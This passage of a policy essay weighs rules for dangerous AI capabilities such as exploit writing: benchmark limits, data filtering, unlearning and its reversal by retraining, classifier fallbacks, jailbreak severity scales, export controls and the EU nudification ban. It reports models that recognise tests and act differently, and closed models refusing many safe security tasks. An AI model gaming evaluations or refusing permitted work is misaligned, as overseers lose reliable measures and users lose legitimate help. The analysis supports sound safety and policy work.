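If a model has a 5% chance of exploiting a flaw on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and more than 99% for 100. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works needs only one success, so a score from single attempts would greatly understate the risk.

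Some recent models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and they may then behave differently. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Investigators could look for those instructions in the cars' software, but a model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone writing instructions for it.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that writes working exploits during a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have been given poor prompts or too few attempts, or may have recognised the test. The developer of a limited version has to prove that the model's ability is low, and benchmarks are worst at showing this.

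According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier" models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test or stop just below the threshold, but it also prevents them from checking their own models, as camera makers can do with their cameras.

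A rule could reduce these problems by fixing a generous budget for each test, letting testers use the tools that attackers use, and counting the best result from several independent teams. It could also set the limit for the limited edition well below the level that worries officials, to allow for abilities that the teams missed. Officials could instead measure the computing power used in training, which a developer can count almost as precisely as a frame rate. But two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in their skill at writing exploits, so a compute threshold could be measured more exactly but would track the danger less well.

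## Requiring developers to remove a capability from a model

A removal rule would require the developer to supply weights that lack the dangerous ability, leaving nothing for a customer or a thief to unlock. Limiting the model's output would not be enough, because the ability could remain in the weights. Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, just as a thermal camera limited to nine frames a second can have the same sensor as the faster version.

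A developer can try to remove a capability by never teaching it to the model or by erasing it after training. The usual safeguards leave the capability in place. A model trained to decline dangerous requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, and so does a model behind a classifier, such as Fable.

The best way to test whether a capability has been removed is to train the model a little further and see whether the capability returns. A model that still has knowledge of virology in its weights can recover it from a few examples, while learning virology from nothing takes a lot of text.

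### Leaving the material out of training

Models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, far more than anyone can read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore sorted them by machine in an experiment on hazardous biology:

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% contained too few to be suspicious and stayed in.
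3. In the strict version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a classifier read the suspicious documents during the final stage of training and put back those it judged harmless. This cut the share discarded at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on what was left, repeating some of it so that every model read 550 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

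The sorting took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, which is small by commercial standards. The team tested them on the biology part of WMDP, a 2024 benchmark whose multiple-choice questions cover topics close to weapons work but are fairly harmless in themselves. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, those trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

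O'Brien's team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining well, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the attempt took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. The team concedes that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer, and expects good training text to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

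In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, after removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept two thirds of the measured knowledge (5.8 of 8.7 points above guessing). Harmless abilities showed no significant drop. The team didn't test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

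One of their results casts doubt on certifying a filter by its accuracy. They tested several classifiers on artificial sample documents. The most accurate was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it only to recheck what a cheaper one had flagged. With this second check, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differed too much from the artificial samples.

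Discarding whole documents is also wasteful, because an article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual words and phrases instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with one 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were filtered, it needed about one 30th. The model trained with word-and-phrase filtering scored close to chance on medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

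Filtering worked better as the models got larger. But commercial models are much larger than the ones tested, and Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses. When they deliberately mislabeled some words, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

### Erasing it afterwards

Filtering is no help with a model that already exists, unless the developer starts again. Unlearning is much cheaper because it changes the finished weights. A widely used method called RMU, published together with WMDP, works roughly like this:

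1. The developer collects text on the subject to be forgotten and ordinary text on other subjects.
2. Further training pushes the network's internal signals toward random noise whenever it reads the first kind of text.
3. The same training penalizes any change in how the network handles the ordinary text.

After unlearning, a model answers questions on the forgotten subject badly, but the knowledge is usually easy to restore. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard unlearning method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the WMDP benchmark's biology questions to 26%, about the same as guessing. Retraining on just 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's improved method, the score after the same retraining was 36%, which is real progress, though 60 examples is a very small attack.

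Other results are worse. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites an experiment in which ten examples on unrelated subjects restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against retraining, and none prevented the model from relearning hazardous biology once the testers had tried enough training settings.

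Researchers can test more directly whether unlearning removed a set of facts by retraining the model on some of them and then asking about the others. If the model had lost the facts, relearning some shouldn't bring back the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which recovery rates exceeded 88% even for the leading methods.

Unlearning could still be useful when the developer keeps the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also found no method that withstood retraining, but it found that reapplying the same correction afterwards took little computation. If the payroll company fine-tunes a model on tax forms through the developer's own service, the developer could repeat the unlearning before the company uses it, so the company wouldn't have to work out whether the tax forms had restored the removed capability.

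### Confining it to a part that can be deleted

Normally, what a model learns about a subject ends up spread through the network. A developer can instead decide in advance where it should go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 main processing units.
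2. When the model read an article labeled as biology, they let the training change only the reserved parts.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network.
4. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

The model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of its training text. The method lost the equivalent of about 5% of the computing spent on general knowledge. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU.

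The main advantage over filtering is that the labels don't have to be perfect. Once the reserved parts start to specialize, they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabeled articles. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish.

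Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a separate module each, so a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects.

They also compared the three approaches on children's stories, where topics such as alien encounters stood in for abilities. In this table, a score of 0.80 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does after 80% of its training.

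| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Deletable modules | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics are high because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. After retraining, though, the unlearned model recovered almost completely, while the other two regained about half of what they had lost. The researchers saw a similar pattern with the four real subjects in a model with 800 million parameters. When they hid half of the labels, the modules did much better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering.

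Roland's team retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that a more determined attacker would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

O'Brien's team suspects that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Hazardous virology fits that description, but a model can learn much of what it needs to write exploits from ordinary code.

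Roland's experiment shows the difficulty of removing a capability, even with a module for cybersecurity. The module was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, which made up 0.25% of all the tokens. Ordinary code made up 15% and stayed in the main network. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it also became worse at attacking software. A payroll company's coding model with the same module deleted could still have learned from the ordinary code what happens when a program doesn't check the length of a field.

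Filtering out the code as well would ruin the product. Even that might not remove the capability, because developers also train models by rewarding them for completing programming tasks, which can teach skills that no document contains. Roland's team doesn't know whether this later training would strengthen or undo the separation between modules.

Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. Based on the model's documentation, the blogger thezvi judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but about the same in cybersecurity. This is some evidence that the effort worked, though a single comparison can't rule out other causes.

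For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws because it had become more capable in general, but it remained well behind at turning them into attacks. Finding flaws therefore seems very hard to separate from good programming, while exploiting them may be partly separable. However, the gap could also mean only that Mythos 5 is the stronger model, and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, became good at exploits without any training aimed at them.

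A rule could try to use this gap by allowing models that find flaws but requiring developers to leave out the ability to exploit them. The payroll engineers would keep most of what they need. But if the developer published the weights, other people could add the missing training:

- *CyberForge* (2026), a project meant to help defenders, used about 1,000 verified software flaws to create training material. It raised scores on a security benchmark by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points, and the models also improved in programming languages that the material didn't cover.
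- *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people carried out a much larger program of this kind, starting from open-weight models.

Copying the best attackers would take more work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get and that labeling flaws takes expertise. Still, neither project had to teach its models to program, which is the most expensive part of the skill and one that a removal rule would not remove.

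### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model can use a fact it never learned if it is given a document containing that fact. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 hard questions about hazardous biology and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts the network's processing of a dangerous subject, stopped models from using the passages. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that models can regain missing abilities through search and other outside tools.

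O'Brien's team replies that if a search engine can find the information, the attacker could look it up without a model. This is a good answer for single facts, but a weaker one for a project that requires someone to read a hundred papers, notice which ones contradict each other and plan the next experiment. A filtered model with strong general reasoning might help a great deal with such a project, and the questions didn't test that.

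The problem is worse for software because the most important document in an attack is the target's code, which the user has to supply anyway. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, a model also wrote far more working exploits when given a proof of concept.

Filtering may still help the developer notice such attempts, but only if the developer runs the model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without the background knowledge will have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which gives a classifier more to detect.

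### What a removal statute would have to specify

"Cybersecurity" would be far too broad a definition of the capability to remove, since it includes engineers' repairs to payroll software. Meta's safety framework, which *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) quotes, uses narrower descriptions. One is breaking into a well-protected corporate network with full automation from start to finish. Another is finding and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. Testers can stage such tasks, but a developer can't tell which training documents contribute to a model's ability to do them. For biology, a list of topics could serve both as the definition and as instructions for filtering the training data.

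A removal rule needs a test of whether the capability is gone, and multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, so it dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. Testers also have to undo any training to refuse, or they may mistake refusal for inability. The statute also has to say whether the model may use documents during the test. If it may, even the models in *Deep Ignorance* would probably show the capability and fail, so a removal rule can realistically test only what a model knows unaided.

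A removal requirement needs a limit on how much of the capability may remain. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, but its exact score varies by luck. With the 868 questions that O'Brien's team kept, a limit of 26% would fail about one such model in four, while a limit of 28% would fail about one in fifty. Tests of exploit writing have no such floor, because nobody writes a working exploit by guessing. But if a model fails to exploit any of the 300 flaws in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that might be enough for an attacker with thousands of targets.

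A removal requirement should specify how much retraining the model must withstand. A fixed number of training steps would be easy to check but would soon be out of date, since an attacker can always run a few thousand more. A budget is better because it can include the cost of expert time and training text. A statute might require the ability to stay below the limit after an independent team has spent $100,000 and three months trying to restore it. A model whose biology training data was filtered might pass, although the budgets in published experiments were too small to show this. A model that relied on unlearning almost certainly wouldn't, and nobody has demonstrated a good coding model that would pass the same test for writing exploits.

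Outsiders would find it hard to certify that a capability has been removed, because only the developer knows what went into the training, and developers say little about it. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weight model, but O'Brien's team found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. Some filters have other purposes. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers screened out personal data and sexual content, and left detection of individual harms for the future.

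An inspector with access to the training data still couldn't confirm that hazardous documents had been removed by reading samples. Suppose there are 400 million documents. If the inspector reads 3,000 at random and finds nothing hazardous, up to 0.1% could still be hazardous, which is 400,000 documents. To rule out even 24,453 hazardous documents, the number O'Brien's team used for retraining, the inspector would have to read about 49,000 documents and find none that were hazardous. A more practical check would be to give a government laboratory the weights and let it try to restore the ability. The developer would have to hand over its filter and training records so that the laboratory knew where to look. The payroll company would only need to keep the certificate and ask for a new one if it retrained the model.

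### The arguments for and against

The strongest reason to require removal is that it still works after the developer loses control of the model. A classifier protects only the service it is attached to, so it can't prevent misuse of the weights elsewhere if someone steals them or the developer publishes them. Removed knowledge would still be missing from those weights until someone restored it. For hazardous biology, the experiments suggest that restoring it would be considerably harder than undoing any safeguard added after training.

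Removing a capability protects less against theft if the developer also keeps a complete version of the model. Modules make this easy, because one training run produces both versions. The public version would contain no virology, but a thief who broke into the developer's systems could still copy the complete one.

Without a complete version, however, legitimate users would lose out. Roland's team notes that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* argues that defenders need AI agents that can attack, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Supporters of removal can reply that the developer could give the complete version to hospitals, laboratories and security firms, and Rathi and Radford propose this for models that the developer runs itself. This is a reasonable compromise for virology, which most customers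 never use. It would help less with exploits, because many people who need to test their own software work at ordinary companies, such as the payroll firm, that a developer would probably not think to include.

The law doesn't need proof that an ability is completely absent from a model. Opponents can also say that nobody can provide such proof, since a failed attempt to restore the ability shows only that one team, with one budget, didn't succeed. But a garage door opener can send a weak version of a detonator's signal without being a detonator, and a regulator could accept a similarly weak trace of virology in a model.

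Someone may later find a better way to restore a removed capability. If the developer runs the model itself, a certificate could expire every year, and the developer could withdraw a model that failed the next test. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so the first test would have to include a generous margin. Removal rules therefore have a fairly narrow use. They suit open-weight models and specialized knowledge, such as hazardous virology, that a developer can filter out of the training data. No developer has yet shown that it could comply with a rule requiring a good coding model to be unable to write exploits.

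## Requiring that a capability not be used

Since removal may not work for exploit writing, a lawmaker may settle for leaving the ability in the model's weights and stopping people from using it. The developer can block dangerous requests, contracts can forbid customers to make them, and the law can punish anyone who carries out an attack or knowingly helps with one. Even the payroll company can comply by not asking the model for attacks.

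### How a developer blocks a request

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public edition of the model that the company also supplies as Mythos 5. Anthropic combined several because none of them is reliable alone:

- In training, it taught the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers check each conversation as it happens, including both what the user asks and what the model writes.
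- Afterwards, Anthropic searches past traffic for patterns of misuse.

Suppose the payroll engineer asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in the code that reads bank files. If a classifier flags the request because it might serve an attack, a weaker model answers instead of Fable, and the engineer gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the weaker model was at first Claude Opus 4.8. The engineer still gets some help, but the weaker model is less useful to an attacker.

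The fallback model has to be weak in the capability being restricted. Anthropic later switched its fallback to Opus 5, which is less capable than Fable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. But Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, so it is a better fallback for questions about biology than for ones about such flaws.

Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent but have a small chance of being harmful. Because of this margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers is still asking for something fairly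 safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate probably varies widely among users, since someone translating contracts will rarely trigger them, while someone repairing code that reads untrusted files may do so every day. When Anthropic added a stricter classifier at the end of June, the company said routine coding and debugging requests would trigger it more often.

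Independent testers ran into the same blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th. The fallback model's answers don't easily explain such a large drop, so the testers may have counted blocked questions as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards sent some of the work to Opus 4.8. The article concludes that nobody can now measure the model directly, because a score without the classifiers describes a version that the public can't use. A regulator would want a score without the classifiers, to see how much harm is possible if they fail, and a score with them, to see what an ordinary customer can do.

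### One harmful request in ten thousand

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

Although the classifier is very accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. Even if it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would still block about ten of them for every harmful one it blocked.

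Accuracy would therefore be a poor legal standard for safeguards. A 99.5% accuracy requirement would ban this classifier, which is useful but right on only 99% of requests, and allow one that never blocked anything. A classifier that blocked nothing would be right on 99.99% of requests, because it would make only 100 mistakes in a million.

A bigger safety margin blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose it raises the share of harmful requests caught to 99.9% but also raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 5%. In a million requests, the developer stops an average of about 0.9 more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongful block costs a user $5 of time, the total cost is $200,000. Whether the larger margin is worth that depends on how often a missed request leads to an attack, which testing the classifier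 can't establish. If one missed request in ten leads to an attack that does $5 million in damage, the larger margin prevents about $450,000 of damage, more than it costs. If only one in a hundred does, it prevents about $45,000, less than it costs.

The share of harmful requests caught is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Someone who rewords a request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close an account after the first few. A better measure is how much time and money a skilled team needs to get a harmful answer out of the whole service, including the account checks.

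Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attempts. If "effective" in a statute meant that no harmful request succeeds, a developer could comply only by withdrawing the model. A workable standard would give independent testers a budget, as under a removal rule, and set a deadline for the developer to fix what they find.

A non-use rule would also need a limit on wrongful blocks. A developer that is fined for every missed attack but not for blocking a legitimate repair has a reason to refuse anything that mentions security. Competition limits such refusals somewhat, since annoyed customers can leave, but it hasn't prevented them. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, five of the seven closed models refused at least 28% of the safe tasks.

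### How serious is a bypass?

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposed four criteria.

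| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak releases abilities that speed up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
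| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Like the marginal threshold for a de minimis rule, the capability criterion compares a jailbreak with what freely available models can already do, so an old jailbreak's score falls as those models improve. Its discoverability score can rise within an hour if someone posts the technique on a forum. An attacker can automate retries, so needing "many retries" is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

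The proposal doesn't yet specify how to combine the four scores. Averaging them could be misleading. A jailbreak that gives one skilled group a broad new ability to attack power grids would score low on discoverability and perhaps on ease, but officials would be unlikely to want to rate it as moderate. It would be safer to let very high scores for capability and breadth determine the rating on their own.

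A severity scale like this would still help a legislature more than the word "effective" does. A law could give developers a day to respond to the most severe jailbreaks and a month for minor ones. Someone other than the developer should confirm the score, because the developer would otherwise be grading a fault in its own product.

### What a contract can forbid

The payroll company also agrees to a usage policy when it buys access. The policy can allow customers to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. A classifier can't enforce this rule, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whoever owns the code, but the customer knows who owns it. The company can pass the rule on to its engineers, limit who has a login and keep records of their requests.

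A developer whose terms ban a use can close an account for breach of contract without proving a crime. But it must first notice the breach, and a criminal who gave a false name loses little. The licence on an open-weight model can contain the same ban, but the developer doesn't see users' requests and has no account to close.

Contracts also work only if the buyer wants the product enough to accept the terms. Anthropic asked the US Defense Department for assurances that it wouldn't use the company's models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith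 Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. Non-use rules rely on the developer keeping some control after the sale, which the government treated as the danger in this case. Congress could settle such disputes by passing a law that requires every seller to impose the limits.

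### What an exporter has to know

In the United States, breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, whether or not a model wrote the exploit. It is harder to decide when the company that supplied the tool is also responsible. The end-use controls in export law are a long-standing answer to that question.

Under the EAR, an exporter needs a license for almost any item if it knows that the buyer will use it for chemical or biological weapons. Similar controls cover certain nuclear and missile uses, and military or intelligence users in listed countries. Americans also need a license to knowingly provide services that support such weapons programs, even if they export nothing. A company that answered questions for a weapons laboratory through a remote model could therefore be in breach.

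As in the "specially designed" test, knowing something includes being aware of a high probability of it. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, such as a customer who won't say what the product is for, a customer who turns down the usual installation and training, or a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter that sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If there are no red flags, it can generally rely on what the customer says, but it can't tell its sales staff to stop asking questions to avoid hearing a bad answer.

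According to Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, an AI system may need a licence under British law if the exporter knows or merely suspects that the system's outputs could support programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

A company that provides remote access to a model sees every request but may know nothing about the sender except an email address and a payment card. An exporter of milling machines, by contrast, knows the buyer's name, address and line of business but can't see what the machine makes after it leaves the factory. Most of BIS's red flags concern the customer, so for remote models they would need replacing with ones about the requests.

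A single classifier flag is a poor substitute because harmful requests are so rare. In the example above, a flagged request has only a 1% chance of being harmful, which is far from a high probability. Repeated flags are stronger evidence. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and flags are independent and have the same error rates as before, an account whose first three requests are all flagged has about a 99% chance of belonging to an attacker. But flags on the same account aren't independent. The payroll engineer looking for flaws in the bank-file code may trigger three in one morning, all for the same innocent reason.

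Someone therefore has to read the conversations. At five minutes each, the 10,098 blocked requests in the example would take about 840 hours to review. A developer could make this manageable by reviewing only accounts with unusual patterns and asking those customers who they are and what they are testing. This requires keeping records, and many businesses want a promise that the developer won't keep them, for instance because their requests contain salary data. A regulator would have to decide whether such a promise is legitimate privacy protection or a way for the developer to avoid learning how customers use the model.

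A company with anonymous users can meet the present knowledge standard quite easily, because it usually lacks the relevant knowledge. The standard is therefore fair to the company but gives weak protection. A rule that treated every flag as knowledge would protect people better, but it would be unfair to the company.

### When the answer is itself the export

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security that a model's answer is sometimes itself a controlled item, in which case the knowledge standard would matter less. Export law defines "technical data" and "technology" by what the information can be used for, so a missile guidance design is controlled whether an engineer drew it, someone photocopied it or a model wrote it.

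The obvious reply is that models learn mostly from public material, and that both the ITAR and the EAR exempt public information. Khawam and Schnabel give three reasons why the exemption won't always apply:

- A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and produce something that no one has ever published.
- The exemptions have conditions. The ITAR list particular channels, such as bookstores and public libraries, while the EAR accept public websites more generally, so the same information can be exempt under one and controlled under the other.
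- An answer to one user isn't a publication, even if anybody could have asked the question.

The argument is strong when the model produces an original design. It is weaker when the model restates a textbook chapter, because a court might well question whether anything secret had been disclosed. The evidence that models produce controlled data may also understate or overstate what they can produce. The Law Reform Institute's testers asked plain questions and did not try to get past safeguards, so a determined adversary might obtain more. But nobody built anything from the answers, so some of them may have been wrong.

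Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for a violation it didn't know about. A developer could investigate every red flag and still break the law with one answer to one user. Khawam and Schnabel describe a trilemma in which the company must classify every answer correctly as the model writes it, block every subject that the control lists touch, or risk penalties. It can't do the first, because an expert may need hours to classify one answer and the result depends on the user's nationality. It can't do the second, because those subjects include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing.

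One proposal is for the government to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, expect less than perfection, and take account of what foreign models can already do. This is sensible, because nobody in the supply chain can meet a duty of zero failures. The developer's own foreign employees may use internal models with fewer safeguards. For them, the proposal recommends the plans that universities and defense companies already use, with staff screening and logs of what people ask.

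Strict rules on outputs could also hinder safety work. A tester checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen dangerous has to get the dangerous answer, and if a foreign colleague reads it, the test may itself count as an export. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue more generally in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the regulations meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

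The outputs argument applies better to missile parts than to exploits, because the control list entry for hacking tools doesn't control the exploit itself. Information for developing an exploit may still need a license, though.

### The European ban on "nudification" systems

The clearest recent statute on a dangerous capability in general-purpose AI systems concerns the ability to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. After the chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, sexualized deepfakes of women and girls flooded the social network X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Because Grok is a general chatbot, a ban on apps made specifically to create such images would not have covered it.

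*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. For companies that put a system on the market, the ban applies if the system is intended to produce such material. It also applies to them if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

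The results for different products and users look like this:

| Case | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| An app marketed for undressing strangers in photographs | Unlawful to sell |
| A general image model that produces such pictures on request and has no safeguards | Unlawful to sell |
| The same model with adequate safeguards | Lawful, although the ability remains |
| A model that can do it only after significant technical modification | Lawful to sell |
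| A furniture shop that uses the model without safeguards to make advertisements | Lawful use; the provider is at fault |
| A business that gets past the safeguards to make such a picture | Unlawful use |

The preamble says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that negotiators added the exception for safeguards to spare general-purpose models that already filter such pictures. The preamble lists acceptable measures, including refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It also lists "data cleaning", which could remove part of the capability, but only as one option.

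The ban suits unplanned abilities much better than the "specially designed" test does. It applies to what a user can foreseeably get from the system, which the developer has the means to find out. A developer can't avoid the ban by showing that it expected customers to make furniture advertisements.

The standard for safeguards is less settled. The binding article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the pictures. The preamble, which guides interpretation, accepts measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Neither sets a numerical limit on missed pictures or wrongful blocks. A provider that keeps the same filters could fall out of compliance as better ones appear. This is probably intended, but it makes compliance hard to plan for. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

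An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from this part of the AI Act, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the developer's duty covers only misuse "without significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. If even brief fine-tuning counts as significant, a developer can publish an open-weight image model with weak safeguards and leave users to remove them. It would be better to judge significance by the skill and time a user needs, so that downloading a ready-made add-on wouldn't count.

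The AI Act's ban largely doesn't apply to private individuals, because the Act's duties on users don't cover people acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Someone who makes such a picture at home is subject to criminal law instead. The company that supplied the system still has its own duty.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. It is too early to call the ban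 a failure, but this suggests that it will work sooner on large developers, which have revenue to lose, than on the operators of sites built for abuse, and that officials will need app stores and search engines to help them reach those operators.

A similar ban on exploits would be harder to obey. An image classifier can detect that a finished picture shows a naked person, and a developer can block all realistic nudes of identifiable people without hurting many customers. The classifier can't detect whether the person consented, but it seldom has to. A request to test a computer system doesn't reveal whether the tester has permission either, but the developer can't refuse all such requests, because finding flaws is part of what the payroll company is paying for.

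### Duties on developers of the strongest models

The EU, California and New York also have broader laws for developers of very capable models. These laws require developers to assess serious risks and respond to them, but don't name a forbidden output. New York's law, which was amended to bring it close to California's, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
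|---|---|---|---|
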